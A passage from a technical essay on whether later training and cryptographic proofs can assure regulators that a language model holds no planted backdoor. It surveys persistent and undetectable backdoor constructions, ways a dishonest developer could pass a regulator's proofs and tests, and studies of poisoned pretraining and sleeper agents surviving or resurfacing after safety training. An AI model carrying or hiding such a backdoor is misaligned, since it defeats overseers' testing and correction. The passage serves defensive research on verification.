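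*Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025), however, reports that later training on harmless data removed backdoors, even though that data did not directly override the trigger. The test was strict because the model had to return a fixed key exactly, and long exact outputs are fragile. If each of 100 tokens keeps a 99% chance of being right, the whole sequence is right only 37% of the time. Still, the result shows that the inactive branch is a poor model of some real backdoors.

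### A network that gradient descent cannot change

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that survival can be certain for a whole network rather than for one branch. They call a network with weights w persistent for a loss ℓ if ∇ℓ(w) = 0, which means that the loss has no slope in any direction at w. Their theorem states that for every network N of depth d there is another network N′ with these properties:

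- N′(x) = N(x) for every input x.
- The size of N′ is at most a constant multiple of the size of N, and its depth is d + 1.
- N′ is persistent for every loss.

A gradient step takes w to w − η · 0 = w, so no number of steps will change N′. N′ computes the same function as N, so if N has a backdoor, N′ has the same one. This counterexample to the unrestricted contract is more general than a backdoor that survives one experiment, because gradient descent fails to remove the backdoor whatever dataset the company declares.

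The idea behind the theorem resembles an error-correcting code, which stores a message with enough redundancy that a reader can recover it after damage to any single character. N′ has that kind of redundancy in its weights, so changing any one of them changes no output. Each entry of the gradient measures the effect of changing one weight with the others fixed, so every entry is zero.

The toy function F(a, b) = ab shows how this can happen and how limited the protection is. At a = b = 0, changing either weight alone leaves F at zero, so both partial derivatives are zero and gradient descent changes neither weight. But if both weights move to 0.1, F becomes 0.01.

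The theorem has the same limitation, because it protects N′ only against a change to any single weight. It does not cover adding random noise to all the weights at once, or resetting a whole layer to random values and retraining it. It also does not cover weight decay, because weight decay acts on the weights directly instead of through the network's outputs. Such measures might destroy the backdoor, but they might also damage the model's useful abilities, and the theorem cannot be used to predict which would happen first.

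The theorem also applies less directly to language models than its wording suggests. The proof covers networks of perceptrons, units that output 0 or 1 depending on whether a weighted sum passes a threshold, and it relies on the final output being 0 or 1. Ordinary gradient descent trains such networks poorly, because a hard threshold has zero slope almost everywhere. A language model outputs probabilities that vary smoothly with its weights, so it would need a separate argument.

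A bigger practical problem for an attacker is that N′ resists all training, including the training its user wants. An honest developer who bought N′ as a base model and ran safety fine-tuning would see that the loss didn't change and the model refused no more requests than before, and would return it.

A regulator might not notice if a dishonest company starts from N′, which fine-tuning leaves unchanged. The statement W* = FT(W₀, D; r) is still true, with W* equal to W₀. The commitments c₀ and c* use different random numbers and hide their contents, so the regulator can't see that they contain the same model. If the company built N′ to already refuse harmful requests, testing the finished model wouldn't reveal that fine-tuning changed nothing. The regulator could catch this case by also requiring a proof that the loss fell during training.

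### Backdoors that persist while the rest of the model trains

A more worrying backdoor would leave the rest of the model free to learn, and Goldwasser and colleagues expect one of their designs to do so. It uses digital signatures, which show who wrote a message. Only someone with a secret key can feasibly sign messages, but anyone with the matching public key can check a signature. In the backdoored model, a small part of the network checks whether the input contains a valid signature. If it does, that part determines the output. Otherwise, the original network does.

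This resembles the inactive branch, except that cryptography now keeps the branch inactive. In the earlier example, we assumed that no fine-tuning data contained the trigger. Here, the data can't contain a trigger unless its author has the secret key or copies an input that the attacker has already signed. A developer could train on a million hostile prompts, and the signature check would still fail on every one. If the check ends in a unit whose output is flat whenever the check fails, as is true of many common units, the check's weights get no gradient. The original network still trains normally, so the developer sees the loss fall.

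Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a simpler version of the backdoor, which uses a secret pattern of n bits instead of a signature. An input chosen without knowledge of the pattern triggers the backdoor with probability 2⁻ⁿ. For n = 128, the chance that any of ten billion fine-tuning examples triggers it by accident is below 10⁻²⁸.

The paper gives this as the intuition for why most natural versions of the signature backdoor persist, but its formal theorem is about N′. The intuition seems sound when the signature check reads the input directly and has its own weights. It is less certain to hold when the check is inside a large language model, where fine-tuning also changes the layers that feed it. Verifying a signature requires exact bits, so a small change in those layers could break the check.

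Another objection is that someone who inspects the weights may notice the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the signature check from an inspector with full access, and they accept that the inspector may find it. They also have designs that nobody can efficiently detect even with all the weights, but they leave open whether those survive gradient descent. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) implements one of these designs but does not test whether it survives gradient descent. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) hid a backdoor in the weights of trained image classifiers and found that fine-tuning reduced its success only inconsistently.

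For one class of networks, persistence and concealment do go together. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, study networks whose first layer multiplies the input by a random matrix A and stays frozen while the later layers train. The backdoor is a secret vector z for which Az is almost zero. Let g stand for all the later layers and β for the most that g can stretch a distance. Then for any input x,

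‖g(A(x + z)) − g(Ax)‖ ≤ β‖Az‖

Adding z changes the input a lot and the output almost not at all. However much training changes g, the right-hand side remains tiny as long as β stays moderate. Yet the weights follow nearly the same probability distribution as those of an honestly trained network, so no test can reliably tell them apart. In an experiment to test this, a network trained on small pictures of clothing had a frozen layer that reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers. A simple classifier using the network's outputs was right about 89% of the time, so the later layers had learned something useful.

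This answers the objection that special structure would be visible, but only for a narrow class of models. The first layer has to be a random matrix that compresses its input, and the later layers can't stretch or shrink distances very much. Language models aren't built that way. The backdoor lets anyone who knows z make two very different inputs produce nearly the same output. That might help get something past a filter, but the result doesn't give them a way to make a model run a command of their choice.

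The cryptographic argument for persistence also doesn't apply to every attacker. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. This attacker can install a secret rule only if the training procedure learns it from those examples, so they can't install a rule that no efficient procedure can learn from examples. In experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, attacks that used a rule of this kind succeeded only at chance level.

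Backdoors of that strength must be inserted some other way, such as through direct control of the weights or of the randomness used in training. A malicious supplier or a company that does its own pretraining has that control. Someone who only plants documents on the web lacks it, so they can't rely on cryptography to keep their backdoor out of reach of the fine-tuning data, though the backdoor may still survive, as the experiments with poisoned data show.

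### Later stages that work on any base model

The argument so far concerns ordinary fine-tuning. A different kind of later stage might satisfy the contract for almost any base model, in which case the regulator would not need a proof of pretraining. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that such stages exist for some simple tasks. They compare removing hidden behaviours without finding them to washing germs off your hands.

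Suppose a model predicts a number from n measurements, and the correct answers lie close to a linear function. A user wants the answer for an input x* but fears that someone has sabotaged the model at exactly that point. The defence picks two random points on a line through x*, queries the model at those points but never at x*, and extrapolates from the two answers to estimate the answer at x*. It repeats this several times and takes the median estimate. Each point, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input, and the user can check the model's accuracy on such inputs beforehand.

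In this setting the contract can be complete. S is the set of all models that are accurate enough on random inputs, an efficient test shows whether W₀ belongs to S, and a theorem guarantees that the corrected answers are safe. The number of queries doesn't grow with n, and the defence needs no new training data, whereas learning the function from scratch would take a number of examples at least proportional to n. However, the basic version of the defence can multiply the model's error by as much as 20n.

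The method works because the correct answers have a known structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also prove that without any structure, the method loses its advantage over training a new model. If a defence uses k fresh examples and q queries to the suspect model, an ordinary learner can do as well without the suspect model, using a number of examples proportional to k + q. Their proof covers defences that only query the model, and they note that other researchers have reached a similar conclusion for defenders who can read the weights.

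A language model has no obvious equivalent of the straight line, because good answers to open-ended requests don't follow a simple formula and a request often has many good answers. Until someone finds a usable structure, a regulator who wants a guarantee has to restrict S and then show that W₀ belongs to it. A proof of pretraining would show that W₀ came from declared data, but the regulator would still have to check whether that data was clean. The alternative is to test W* for P directly, which requires neither the contract nor knowledge of where W₀ came from.

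## The case for examining the finished model instead of its history

Two copies of the same weights behave identically, even if one came from honest training and the other from a saboteur. A regulator who cares about behaviour might therefore test the finished model, W*, and ignore how the company made it. On this view, a model's history matters only as evidence about the model, and the regulator can get such evidence more directly by testing it.

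A test that brings out a hidden behaviour works equally well whether a poisoned web page, a malicious supplier, the company or an accident put it there. The company doesn't have to disclose its data or prove anything about pretraining, and the cost of testing depends on how much the regulator tests rather than on how long the company trained.

The regulator wants to know how the model behaves on every input but can test only some of them. If it knew that every training stage was clean, it would have some reason to trust the model on untested inputs. Test results are much weaker evidence about those inputs.

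### Committing first and testing second

A company that keeps its weights secret won't let the regulator run the tests itself. The regulator could send prompts to the company's service, but the company might answer them with a different, better-behaved model. Liang and colleagues designed zkLLMPoT for this situation. Despite its name, which is short for zero-knowledge proof of training, it doesn't prove any training steps. It proves the score of a committed model on a test that the regulator chooses:

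1. The regulator fixes a scoring rule ℒ and the range of scores it will accept.
2. The company commits to its weights W*.
3. The regulator chooses the test sequences S and sends them to the company.
4. The company runs its model f on S and proves that the score is v = ℒ(f(S; W*)).
5. The regulator accepts if the proof is valid and v lies in the range.

The company should commit to its weights before it sees S. Otherwise, a company whose model complied with most harmful requests could train it to refuse the few hundred in S, commit to the result and produce a valid proof of an excellent score. Each set of prompts works only once, because a company that fails can train on them before it tries again. The regulator should therefore draw fresh prompts for every attempt and count the failed attempts.

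For a safety test, the score can be the loss on a refusal, −log p(y | x), where x is a harmful request and y is a refusal. A loss of 0.05 means the model gives that refusal a probability of about 95%. A high loss is harder to interpret, since the model might refuse in different words. Averages can also hide rare failures. Over 10,000 prompts, one disastrous failure with a loss of 20 raises the mean by only 0.002, so a regulator looking for such failures should ask for a separate score on each prompt.

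The proof works backwards through the network. For each layer, the company reduces a claim about the output to one claim about the layer's weights and another about its input, which is the output of the layer below. The regulator checks that the claims of neighbouring layers match. This leaves only claims about the test sequences, which the regulator already has, and the committed weights. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Liang and colleagues put the chance of proving a false score at about 2⁻¹²⁷.

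Since the proof involves no training steps, the time it takes doesn't depend on how long the model trained. Liang and colleagues estimate that, for a sequence of 512 tokens, proving the covered operators takes 41–59 seconds on one GPU for models with 1.1–1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds at 13 billion. Verification takes less than half a second. The company also has to commit to the weights, which takes 138–206 seconds for the smaller models, but it can reuse that commitment in later tests. Liang and colleagues estimated all these times for a complete proof by timing individual operations on synthetic numbers and adding up the results, with some interpolation for the larger models.

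Each figure covers only one sequence. If proving time grows in proportion to the number of prompts, testing a model with 13 billion weights on 10,000 prompts would take about 360 GPU-hours. Going by the VeriLoRA timings, proving fine-tuning on 10,000 examples would take about 690 GPU-hours at that size, although the GPUs and sequence lengths differ. Testing would therefore take somewhat less computation than proving the fine-tuning stage, and far less than proving pretraining.

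The proof covers a copy of the weights rounded to integers, so the company should either deploy that copy or show that the original behaves the same way. Showing that customers get the committed model would take separate proofs of individual answers, as it would with a proof of fine-tuning, and at these speeds the company could prove only a sample of the answers.

### The chance of meeting a trigger

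Suppose that a backdoor's trigger occurs in a fraction q of ordinary prompts and always sets off the planted behaviour. The chance that a test of n random prompts contains the trigger at least once is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≈ nq

where the approximation holds if nq is small. If the trigger occurs in one prompt in a billion, 10,000 random prompts include it with probability 1 in 100,000. The backdoored model would almost certainly pass, and the proof of its perfect score would be valid.

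The regulator would need to test about 3 billion prompts for a 95% chance of hitting this trigger. Proving the scores would take one GPU roughly 3,900 to 5,600 years, at 41–59 seconds per prompt. The regulator can, however, conclude from 10,000 clean results, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1 in 3,300 ordinary prompts set off bad behaviour.

That bound is somewhat useful for behaviour that arose by accident, provided the test prompts resemble the ones that users send. But a service that handles a billion prompts a day could have 300,000 failures a day and still be within it. The bound is of very little use for a planted backdoor. A rare trigger makes the backdoor harder to find but no less harmful, because anyone who knows the trigger can put it in every prompt they send.

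Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues make the same point with a bank that buys a loan classifier. The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy on a sample of past applications, but this will miss wrong answers on rare inputs. A regulator could improve on random sampling by trying plausible triggers, such as odd strings, dates or the names of particular organisations. This might catch a careless attacker, but no efficient search that relies on queries alone can find the signature backdoor from the previous section. Searching the weights for backdoors requires access that a company using zkLLMPoT doesn't give.

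Even that access might not be enough to build a good test. Kaneko points out that having the weights does not by itself give a defender representative examples of the trigger. In practice, defenders get these examples from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, or from investigating incidents. A regulator who can't count on either source might look for a way to make triggers ineffective without finding them.

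### Averaging over noisy inputs

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analyse a method that leaves the model alone and changes how people use it. Let h be a suspect model that takes a list of d numbers and returns a number between −1 and 1. Instead of relying on h(x), the user adds random noise to x many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and averages the results:

h̃(x) = E[h(x + t)], with t ~ N(0, σ²I)

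Here t is a list of d independent random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the trigger is a small, precise change to the input, the noise should overwhelm it.

The theorem has two parts. For any model h, including one that a saboteur designed,

|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ (e√2 / σ) · ‖x − x′‖

so a small change to the input can change the averaged answer only slightly. The other part limits the damage to accuracy, and it does need assumptions. If ordinary inputs are spread uniformly over some region, and the correct answer changes by at most L per unit of distance, then averaging raises the mean error by at most 2Lσ√d.

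If d = 10,000, L = 0.001 and σ = 1, a trigger that moves the input by a distance of 0.1 can change the averaged answer by at most 0.38, and averaging adds at most 0.2 to the mean error. Raising σ to 10 would give the same protection against triggers ten times as large. But the bound on the added error would rise to 2, the whole range of the output, so it would no longer guarantee anything about accuracy. The user could still measure the accuracy of h̃ and might find it acceptable.

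The number of runs doesn't depend on the size of the input or the model, but it isn't small. The standard bound requires about 1,060 runs to get within 0.1 of the true average with 99% confidence.

The user must also know roughly how large the trigger is. An attacker who knows σ can choose a larger trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues note that error-correcting codes could make their signature backdoor survive noise that is small compared with the trigger, and they warn that the method does not give absolute immunity.

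Another weakness is that the first inequality guarantees only that nearby inputs get similar answers, and those answers could all be wrong. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues imagine a tax authority that buys a fraud detector from a dishonest supplier. The supplier might sell tax evaders a trick for getting their returns approved, such as a tiny change to how they write their address. Averaging the detector's answers over noisy copies of each return could block this. But if the supplier makes the detector approve every return close to one favoured person's, the noisy copies of that person's return get the wrong answer too, and so does the average. Such returns are so rare that the detector's overall accuracy would hardly suffer.

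This method is a poor fit for language models. Text is made of discrete tokens, so a user can't add a little normally distributed noise to a word. The user could instead add it to the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model, and the first inequality would then hold for any score between −1 and 1. But replacing one token can move its vector a long way, and a trigger may be a whole phrase. The assumption behind the accuracy bound is also doubtful, since changing "do" to "don't" can reverse the right answer.

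A cruder approach is to delete words at random or paraphrase the prompt. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested both on a type of language model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Random deletion harmed the model's answers too much for the protection it gave. After paraphrasing, a backdoor triggered by an emoji still had an attack success rate of 94.92%. Paraphrasing might work better against other triggers, such as a meaningless string that a rewriter would drop, but a user who doesn't know the trigger can't rely on that.

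### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The tax example suggests querying the model far from the input in question, where a saboteur who wants to keep the model accurate can't corrupt much. The defence for linear functions in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* does this by extrapolating along a line through the input x*.

The user has to choose the points on that line carefully. Suppose the possible inputs fill a ball in 100 dimensions and x* is at its centre. Less than one part in 10³⁰ of the ball's volume lies within half a radius of the centre, so a saboteur could corrupt that entire inner region without measurably reducing accuracy. If the user picked points uniformly along a radius, half of them would land in that region. In the defence, the user instead picks each distance with probability proportional to the volume at that distance, so nearly all the points are close to the surface.

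Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call a defence secure if its output is almost indistinguishable from a random draw from a fixed collection of clean models. Each task has its own collection, chosen without reference to the supplier's model. The guarantee must hold for any model the supplier delivers, as long as that model is accurate enough on average. The defence need not recover the correct answer every time, but a supplier gains nothing from a backdoor, because the user ends up with practically the same model with or without it.

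The linear method achieves a weaker version of this. Its answers stay within a certain distance of a clean answer, but the supplier can influence where they fall within that range. A refined method prevents the supplier from pushing the average answer in one direction, if the user has some fresh examples whose errors are random rather than malicious.

For another class of functions, the defence meets the full definition and produces an entire clean model. The inputs are lists of n values, each +1 or −1, with all lists equally likely. Every function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of the values. The majority vote of three values, for instance, is

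maj(a, b, c) = ½a + ½b + ½c − ½abc

Suppose the right answer is the majority vote of three particular values out of 1,000, and the user doesn't know which three. The supplier's model gives the wrong answer when ten other values match a secret pattern, which happens on one input in 1,024, and is correct otherwise. This backdoor changes the weight of each product by at most 2/1,024, or about 0.002, so the four products with weights near ½ still stand out.

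The defence queries the supplier's model, using Goldreich and Levin's algorithm to find the products with large weights. It then discards the supplier's weights, estimates new ones for those products from fresh, trustworthy examples, and builds a new model from them. The backdoor consists of a great many weights that are too small for the algorithm to find, so the new model doesn't contain it.

No other backdoor would do better, because the accuracy requirement limits how far the supplier can change any weight. Suppose every nonzero weight in the true function is at least τ in size, and both the true function and the supplier's model have a mean squared error of at most (τ/6)² on the labels. Then each weight differs by at most τ/3 between the two, so in the supplier's model the weights that belong in the function are at least 2τ/3 in size and the rest are at most τ/3. In the example, τ is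 ½, and the backdoored model's error of 0.0039 is within the limit of 0.0069.

The user generally has to take the assumption about the true function on trust, and the assumption has to be quite restrictive for the defence to be useful. A similar method works when the right answers follow a polynomial of degree k in n measurements, but the error can grow by a factor on the order of (nk²)ᵏ. With 100 measurements and a cubic polynomial, the factor is about 700 million, so the supplier's model would have to be extremely accurate to begin with.

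Requests to a language model have no known structure that would let a user send several random-looking requests instead and work out the original answer from the replies. The proofs also assume that inputs are uniformly distributed over a known set, but real prompts don't follow any distribution that simple. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues leave open whether such a defence is possible for broader families of functions that occur in real data, and whether access to the weights would help.

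### Removal methods for language models

Researchers have also tested removal methods directly on language models, relying on experiments rather than a guarantee. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) builds on the observation that different backdoors for the same task can produce very similar changes inside a model, even when their triggers differ. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to respond normally to that trigger, in the hope that this also disables the unknown backdoor.

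*Plato's Form* (2026) uses pairs of clean and backdoored models to work out how backdoors typically change the weights, then suppresses the matching components in the suspect model. In tests on two language models, this balanced removing backdoors and preserving performance better than six earlier methods. It also did little harm to models without a backdoor, which matters to a defender who can't tell whether a model has one.

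Both methods depend on the unknown backdoor resembling ones that the defender can make. That assumption may be reasonable against an outsider who poisoned some web pages, but a dishonest company could try the published methods on its own model in private and keep only a backdoor that survives them.

If the weights are secret, the company would also have to carry out the removal itself, and the regulator would need evidence that it did. If the removal method is a form of training, the company could declare it as the procedure FT and provide a proof of fine-tuning. The regulator would then know that the company had applied the method to W₀, but would still have only experimental evidence that the method works.

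## Does safety training remove behaviour planted earlier?

Most developers train the model on refusals and good answers without using a special removal method, so any removal of a hidden behaviour is a side effect. Experimental results vary widely, from backdoors that stopped working within 32 training steps to one that worked far more often after clean fine-tuning than before it. Later training seems to work best when its examples contradict the planted behaviour, but the studies also differ in who planted the behaviour, at what stage, and how much training followed.

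### Early results

Hubinger and colleagues reported in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that backdoors fine-tuned into language models could survive later safety training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data instead in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then trained the models on clean conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers.

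Three of the four planted behaviours measurably persisted after safety training. One trigger made the models produce gibberish, and some did so on every triggered prompt. Another made them repeat text from their prompts. The third behaviour needed no trigger, and the models favoured a chosen product or a false fact whenever a user asked about it. The fourth, which was meant to make the models comply with harmful requests, did not measurably persist.

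Safety training directly contradicted the fourth behaviour, harmful compliance, but probably had little to do with printer brands or the relative sizes of Texas and California. That would explain the pattern. However, the trigger for harmful compliance still had some effect, often making the model's answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn the full behaviour, so safety training may be less responsible for its absence than the result suggests.

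### Training that contradicts the behaviour

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the effect of contradiction more directly. Their backdoor made a model switch from English to German, with German standing in for misconduct. For the later training, they wrote 2,000 examples in which a user asks a question in German and the model answers in English. This matches the position of a developer who knows what kind of misconduct to train against but not what triggers it.

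The researchers planted the backdoor in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, by resuming its pretraining with some poisoned data. After 250 steps on the new examples, the attack success rate was close to zero, whether or not the model had first had ordinary instruction training on 52,000 examples. They used LoRA for the instruction training, and the earlier evidence suggested that LoRA is poor at removing backdoors. This weakness evidently matters less when the examples directly counter the behaviour.

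The same approach worked less well on GPT-3.5-turbo, a commercial model in which the researchers had planted the backdoor through fine-tuning. Training on about 100 contradicting examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%, but training on 1,000 examples did not bring it to zero.

These examples were nearly the exact opposite of the planted behaviour. Developers can write such examples for harmful requests because they know a model might comply with them. Writing them for a rare act of sabotage that nobody has thought of is much harder. Souly and colleagues say they did not assess whether backdoors survive realistic safety training.

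Fine-tuning on enough clean data may weaken a backdoor even when the data doesn't contradict the planted behaviour and has little to do with it. In another experiment, researchers taught a Llama model with 8 billion weights to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, then fine-tuned it on harmless instructions. After 100,000 of these instructions, the trigger's success rate was near zero.

Continued clean pretraining removed backdoors slowly. In one Pythia run, the backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each doubling of the training lowered it by about the same amount. The researchers also compared three backdoors planted with different mixtures of poisoned and clean data. All three worked almost every time at first, but they faded at different speeds. One initially faded faster than another but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps.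 A regulator therefore can't predict how long a backdoor will last just from how well it works at the start.

### The same backdoor in five models

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication posted on the Alignment Forum, shows how much the result can depend on details. The researchers trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights to repeat a hostile phrase whenever a trigger appeared, and every model did so 100% of the time. They then tried two kinds of clean training. One used examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, as ordinary safety training does, and the other used ordinary questions answered in the style of a pirate.

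The five models differed in size and in how the researchers had planted the backdoor. In some cases they used answers distilled from a model that had reasoned step by step. They also tried two optimizers, Adam and SOAP.

| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimizer | Tokens used to plant the backdoor | After training on good answers | After training on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Mostly gone | Gone |
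| Llama 70B | No | Adam | 181 million | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | 127 million | Still present | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | 37 million | Still present | Still present |

The training that most resembled real safety training failed to remove the planted behaviour in four of the five cases. Pirate training did better, but it lowered the models' scores on general benchmarks. The researchers expected further training to recover most of that loss.

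The backdoor in the last model survived every attempt to remove it, including full fine-tuning at learning rates too high for practical use. One such run, with pirate answers, cut the rate to about 50% but also lowered the model's score on a mathematics test by more than 20%. In other tests, more training generally made a backdoor harder to remove, but this one had received by far the least training. Something else must have made it hard to remove, and the researchers don't know what.

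They also tried good-answer training on similar backdoored models that other people had made, and it removed the backdoors with little loss of performance. They might have concluded that ordinary safety training works if they had tested only those models, or that nothing works if they had tested only the case in the last row of the table.

The learning rate also mattered. On the 70-billion-weight models, pirate training at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ stopped the behaviour in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as long. A proof of fine-tuning would at least help here, because the declared procedure includes the learning rate and the number of steps. A regulator could see whether these were too low to have much chance of removing a planted behaviour.

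### Suppression and removal

A behaviour marked "gone" in the table may still be present in the model. When the researchers trained a pirate-trained model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, although the new training didn't contain the trigger. They concluded that pirate training had suppressed the behaviour without removing it.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that after the trigger a model chooses among three responses. The planted response has a score of 5, an ordinary answer has 2 and a pirate answer has 0. The softmax function makes each probability proportional to e raised to the score, so the model gives the planted response with probability

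e⁵ / (e⁵ + e² + e⁰) ≈ 95%

Pirate training raises the pirate answer's score to 8 and leaves the other two scores unchanged. The probability of the planted response falls to about 5%, so trying the trigger a few times in a test might well miss it. If later training returns the pirate score to 0, the probability of the planted response goes back to 95%. To remove the backdoor, training would have to lower the planted response's own score, which is still 5.

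Sometimes the backdoor returned as the same training continued. In several runs on good answers, the rate of hostile responses fell and then rose again. The researchers could not predict when this would happen. A company that stopped training at the low point could honestly report that its safety stage had worked.

This limits what the successful removals show. The near-zero results that Souly and colleagues report show that the behaviour had stopped, but nobody then tested whether further harmless training would bring it back. This matters in practice because a company's customers may fine-tune the finished model. The proof and the regulator's tests would both concern W*, but a suppressed backdoor could return in a customer's version of it.

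### A backdoor from a supplier

Zhan and colleagues studied a scenario in which a developer receives a backdoored model and trains it to fix software bugs. They planted the backdoor by fine-tuning coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights, after which all three misbehaved on every test input that contained the trigger. The developer then ran 3,000 steps of clean supervised fine-tuning and 150 steps of reinforcement learning.

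Supervised fine-tuning cut the attack success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in the three models, in order of size. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%. A supplier who prepared the 7-billion-weight model for later training could raise its final attack success rate to 76%.

Each figure comes from one try on each of 100 inputs. Seven successes out of 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 14%, so the changes of one percentage point during reinforcement learning are too small to distinguish from chance. The drop from 100% is far too large to be chance. Clean supervised fine-tuning removed most of the misbehaviour, and reinforcement learning had little effect on the rest.

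That is unsurprising, since the reinforcement learning gave the model full reward for fixing a bug and partial reward for a patch that resembled the right one. The tasks weren't designed to contain the trigger, so the model had no occasion to misbehave and lose reward for it.

More supervised training helped more with new examples than with old ones. Another 3,100 steps on the same examples lowered the 7-billion-weight model's rate of the behaviour from 20% to 17%. A further 3,100 steps from near that point, on examples the model hadn't seen before, lowered it to 2%. The researchers point out that the new examples recorded failed attempts to fix bugs, while the old ones recorded successes, so novelty may not fully explain the drop. They also didn't establish whether the model remained as useful or whether the behaviour could return.

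An earlier version of the experiment, which divided the data slightly differently, gave much higher figures. After supervised fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 40% in the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 20% in the main experiment, and 49% in the 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 8%. In the earlier version, the data for planting the backdoor overlapped slightly with the developer's own data, but the two sets shared only two complete examples. This seemingly minor difference made the smaller model's rate about six times higher.

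In the same version, reinforcement learning clearly made one backdoor stronger. When the trigger appeared at the first opportunity in a task, the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of backdoor behaviour rose from 51% to 70%. Sampling error on 100 inputs would rarely produce a change this large, but the result comes from only one training run.

The backdoor in the largest model would also have been hard to miss, because planting it made the model much worse at programming. The model solved 101 of 300 standard programming tasks before the researchers planted the backdoor and 20 afterwards, so a buyer who checked the advertised score would have rejected it. The result for that model shows that a backdoor can survive safety training, but a real supplier would need a way to plant one with less damage.

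### A backdoor that emerged during clean fine-tuning

In these experiments, the behaviour was strong at first and later training weakened it. Hu and colleagues saw nearly the opposite in Qwen3 models of three sizes. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data to plant a malicious command and kept every later stage clean.

Each cell in the table shows Pass@32, followed by the single-try rate in brackets, both averaged over three training runs.

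| Trigger and model size | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text, 0.6B | 8.0% (0.3%) | 14.2% (0.7%) | 15.4% (0.8%) | 13.1% (0.7%) |
| Natural text, 1.7B | 2.9% (0.1%) | 55.9% (14.1%) | 56.0% (13.6%) | 51.9% (10.9%) |
| Natural text, 4B | 30.2% (3.8%) | 92.0% (48.7%) | 91.3% (48.3%) | 92.7% (50.9%) |
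| Rare string, 4B | 0.4% (0.0%) | 13.1% (2.2%) | 13.8% (2.3%) | 10.5% (1.8%) |

The base models showed little of the behaviour until the researchers fine-tuned them on clean data. With the natural-text trigger, the 1.7-billion-weight model misbehaved on one try in a thousand before fine-tuning and about one in seven afterwards. The largest model's base figure of 30.2% is somewhat misleading because it averages three runs, the lowest at 1.3% and the highest at 85.0%, so the third must have been about 4.3%. The base model therefore rarely misbehaved in two of the three runs, but after supervised fine-tuning all three had a Pass@32 above 80%.

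Clean data can't have taught the models the malicious command, since unpoisoned models never produced it. A more likely explanation, which Hu and colleagues give, is that the base models had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test. They also scored about zero on ordinary command-line requests in that format. Fine-tuning taught them to answer requests with commands, which let them act on the association between trigger and malicious command they had learned in pretraining.

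This result is awkward for anyone relying on a proof of fine-tuning. The company would prove that it carried out the clean stage exactly as declared, but the backdoor became usable during that stage. In most of these runs, a regulator who tested the base model beforehand with the same prompts would have seen very little sign of the backdoor.

In the later training, safety examples made up about a tenth of the supervised data and all of the preference data, but they concerned harmful requests from users. The test prompts were innocent requests for help with a computer, so the safety examples had little bearing on them. Half of the remaining supervised data consisted of command-line tasks and similar technical material, but it didn't remove the behaviour either. This fits the first-order calculation given earlier, in which clean examples weaken a backdoor only if their gradient happens to oppose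 it.

The backdoor also worked on trigger texts that weren't in the poisoned documents. After supervised fine-tuning, the largest model had a Pass@32 of 92.0% on unseen trigger texts and 92.2% on those in the documents. It had learned a general pattern, so a developer who found one trigger text and trained only against that one might not disable the others.

The evidence does not show that poison in pretraining data usually survives safety training. When the researchers wrote the poisoned documents in a second way, the largest model's final Pass@32 was 3.2% for the natural-text trigger and 0.0% for the rare string. In single runs with the rare string, cutting the poison from 0.1% of the data to 0.01% reduced the final Pass@32 from 20.0% to 0.8%, although a run with 0.0005% ended at 1.4%.

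The planted command was also fixed text. Hu and colleagues leave open whether a behaviour that adapts to the situation, such as inserting a different subtle flaw into each program, would last as well.

### Comparing the studies

The headline figures exaggerate some of the differences, because 92.7% is a Pass@32 rate and the figures from Zhan and colleagues count one try per input. On single tries, the rates are 50.9% and 7–20%. This comparison is still inexact, because one study sampled the model's words at random and the other always took the most likely word.

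| Study | How the behaviour got in | Clean training that followed | Single-try success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Poisoned pretraining data | Good answers, then preference pairs | Gibberish: up to 100%. Harmful compliance: no measurable rise |
| Souly and colleagues, Pythia | Poisoned data in resumed pretraining | 250 steps contradicting the behaviour | Near 0% |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo | Poisoned fine-tuning data | Up to 1,000 examples contradicting the behaviour | Below 30% |
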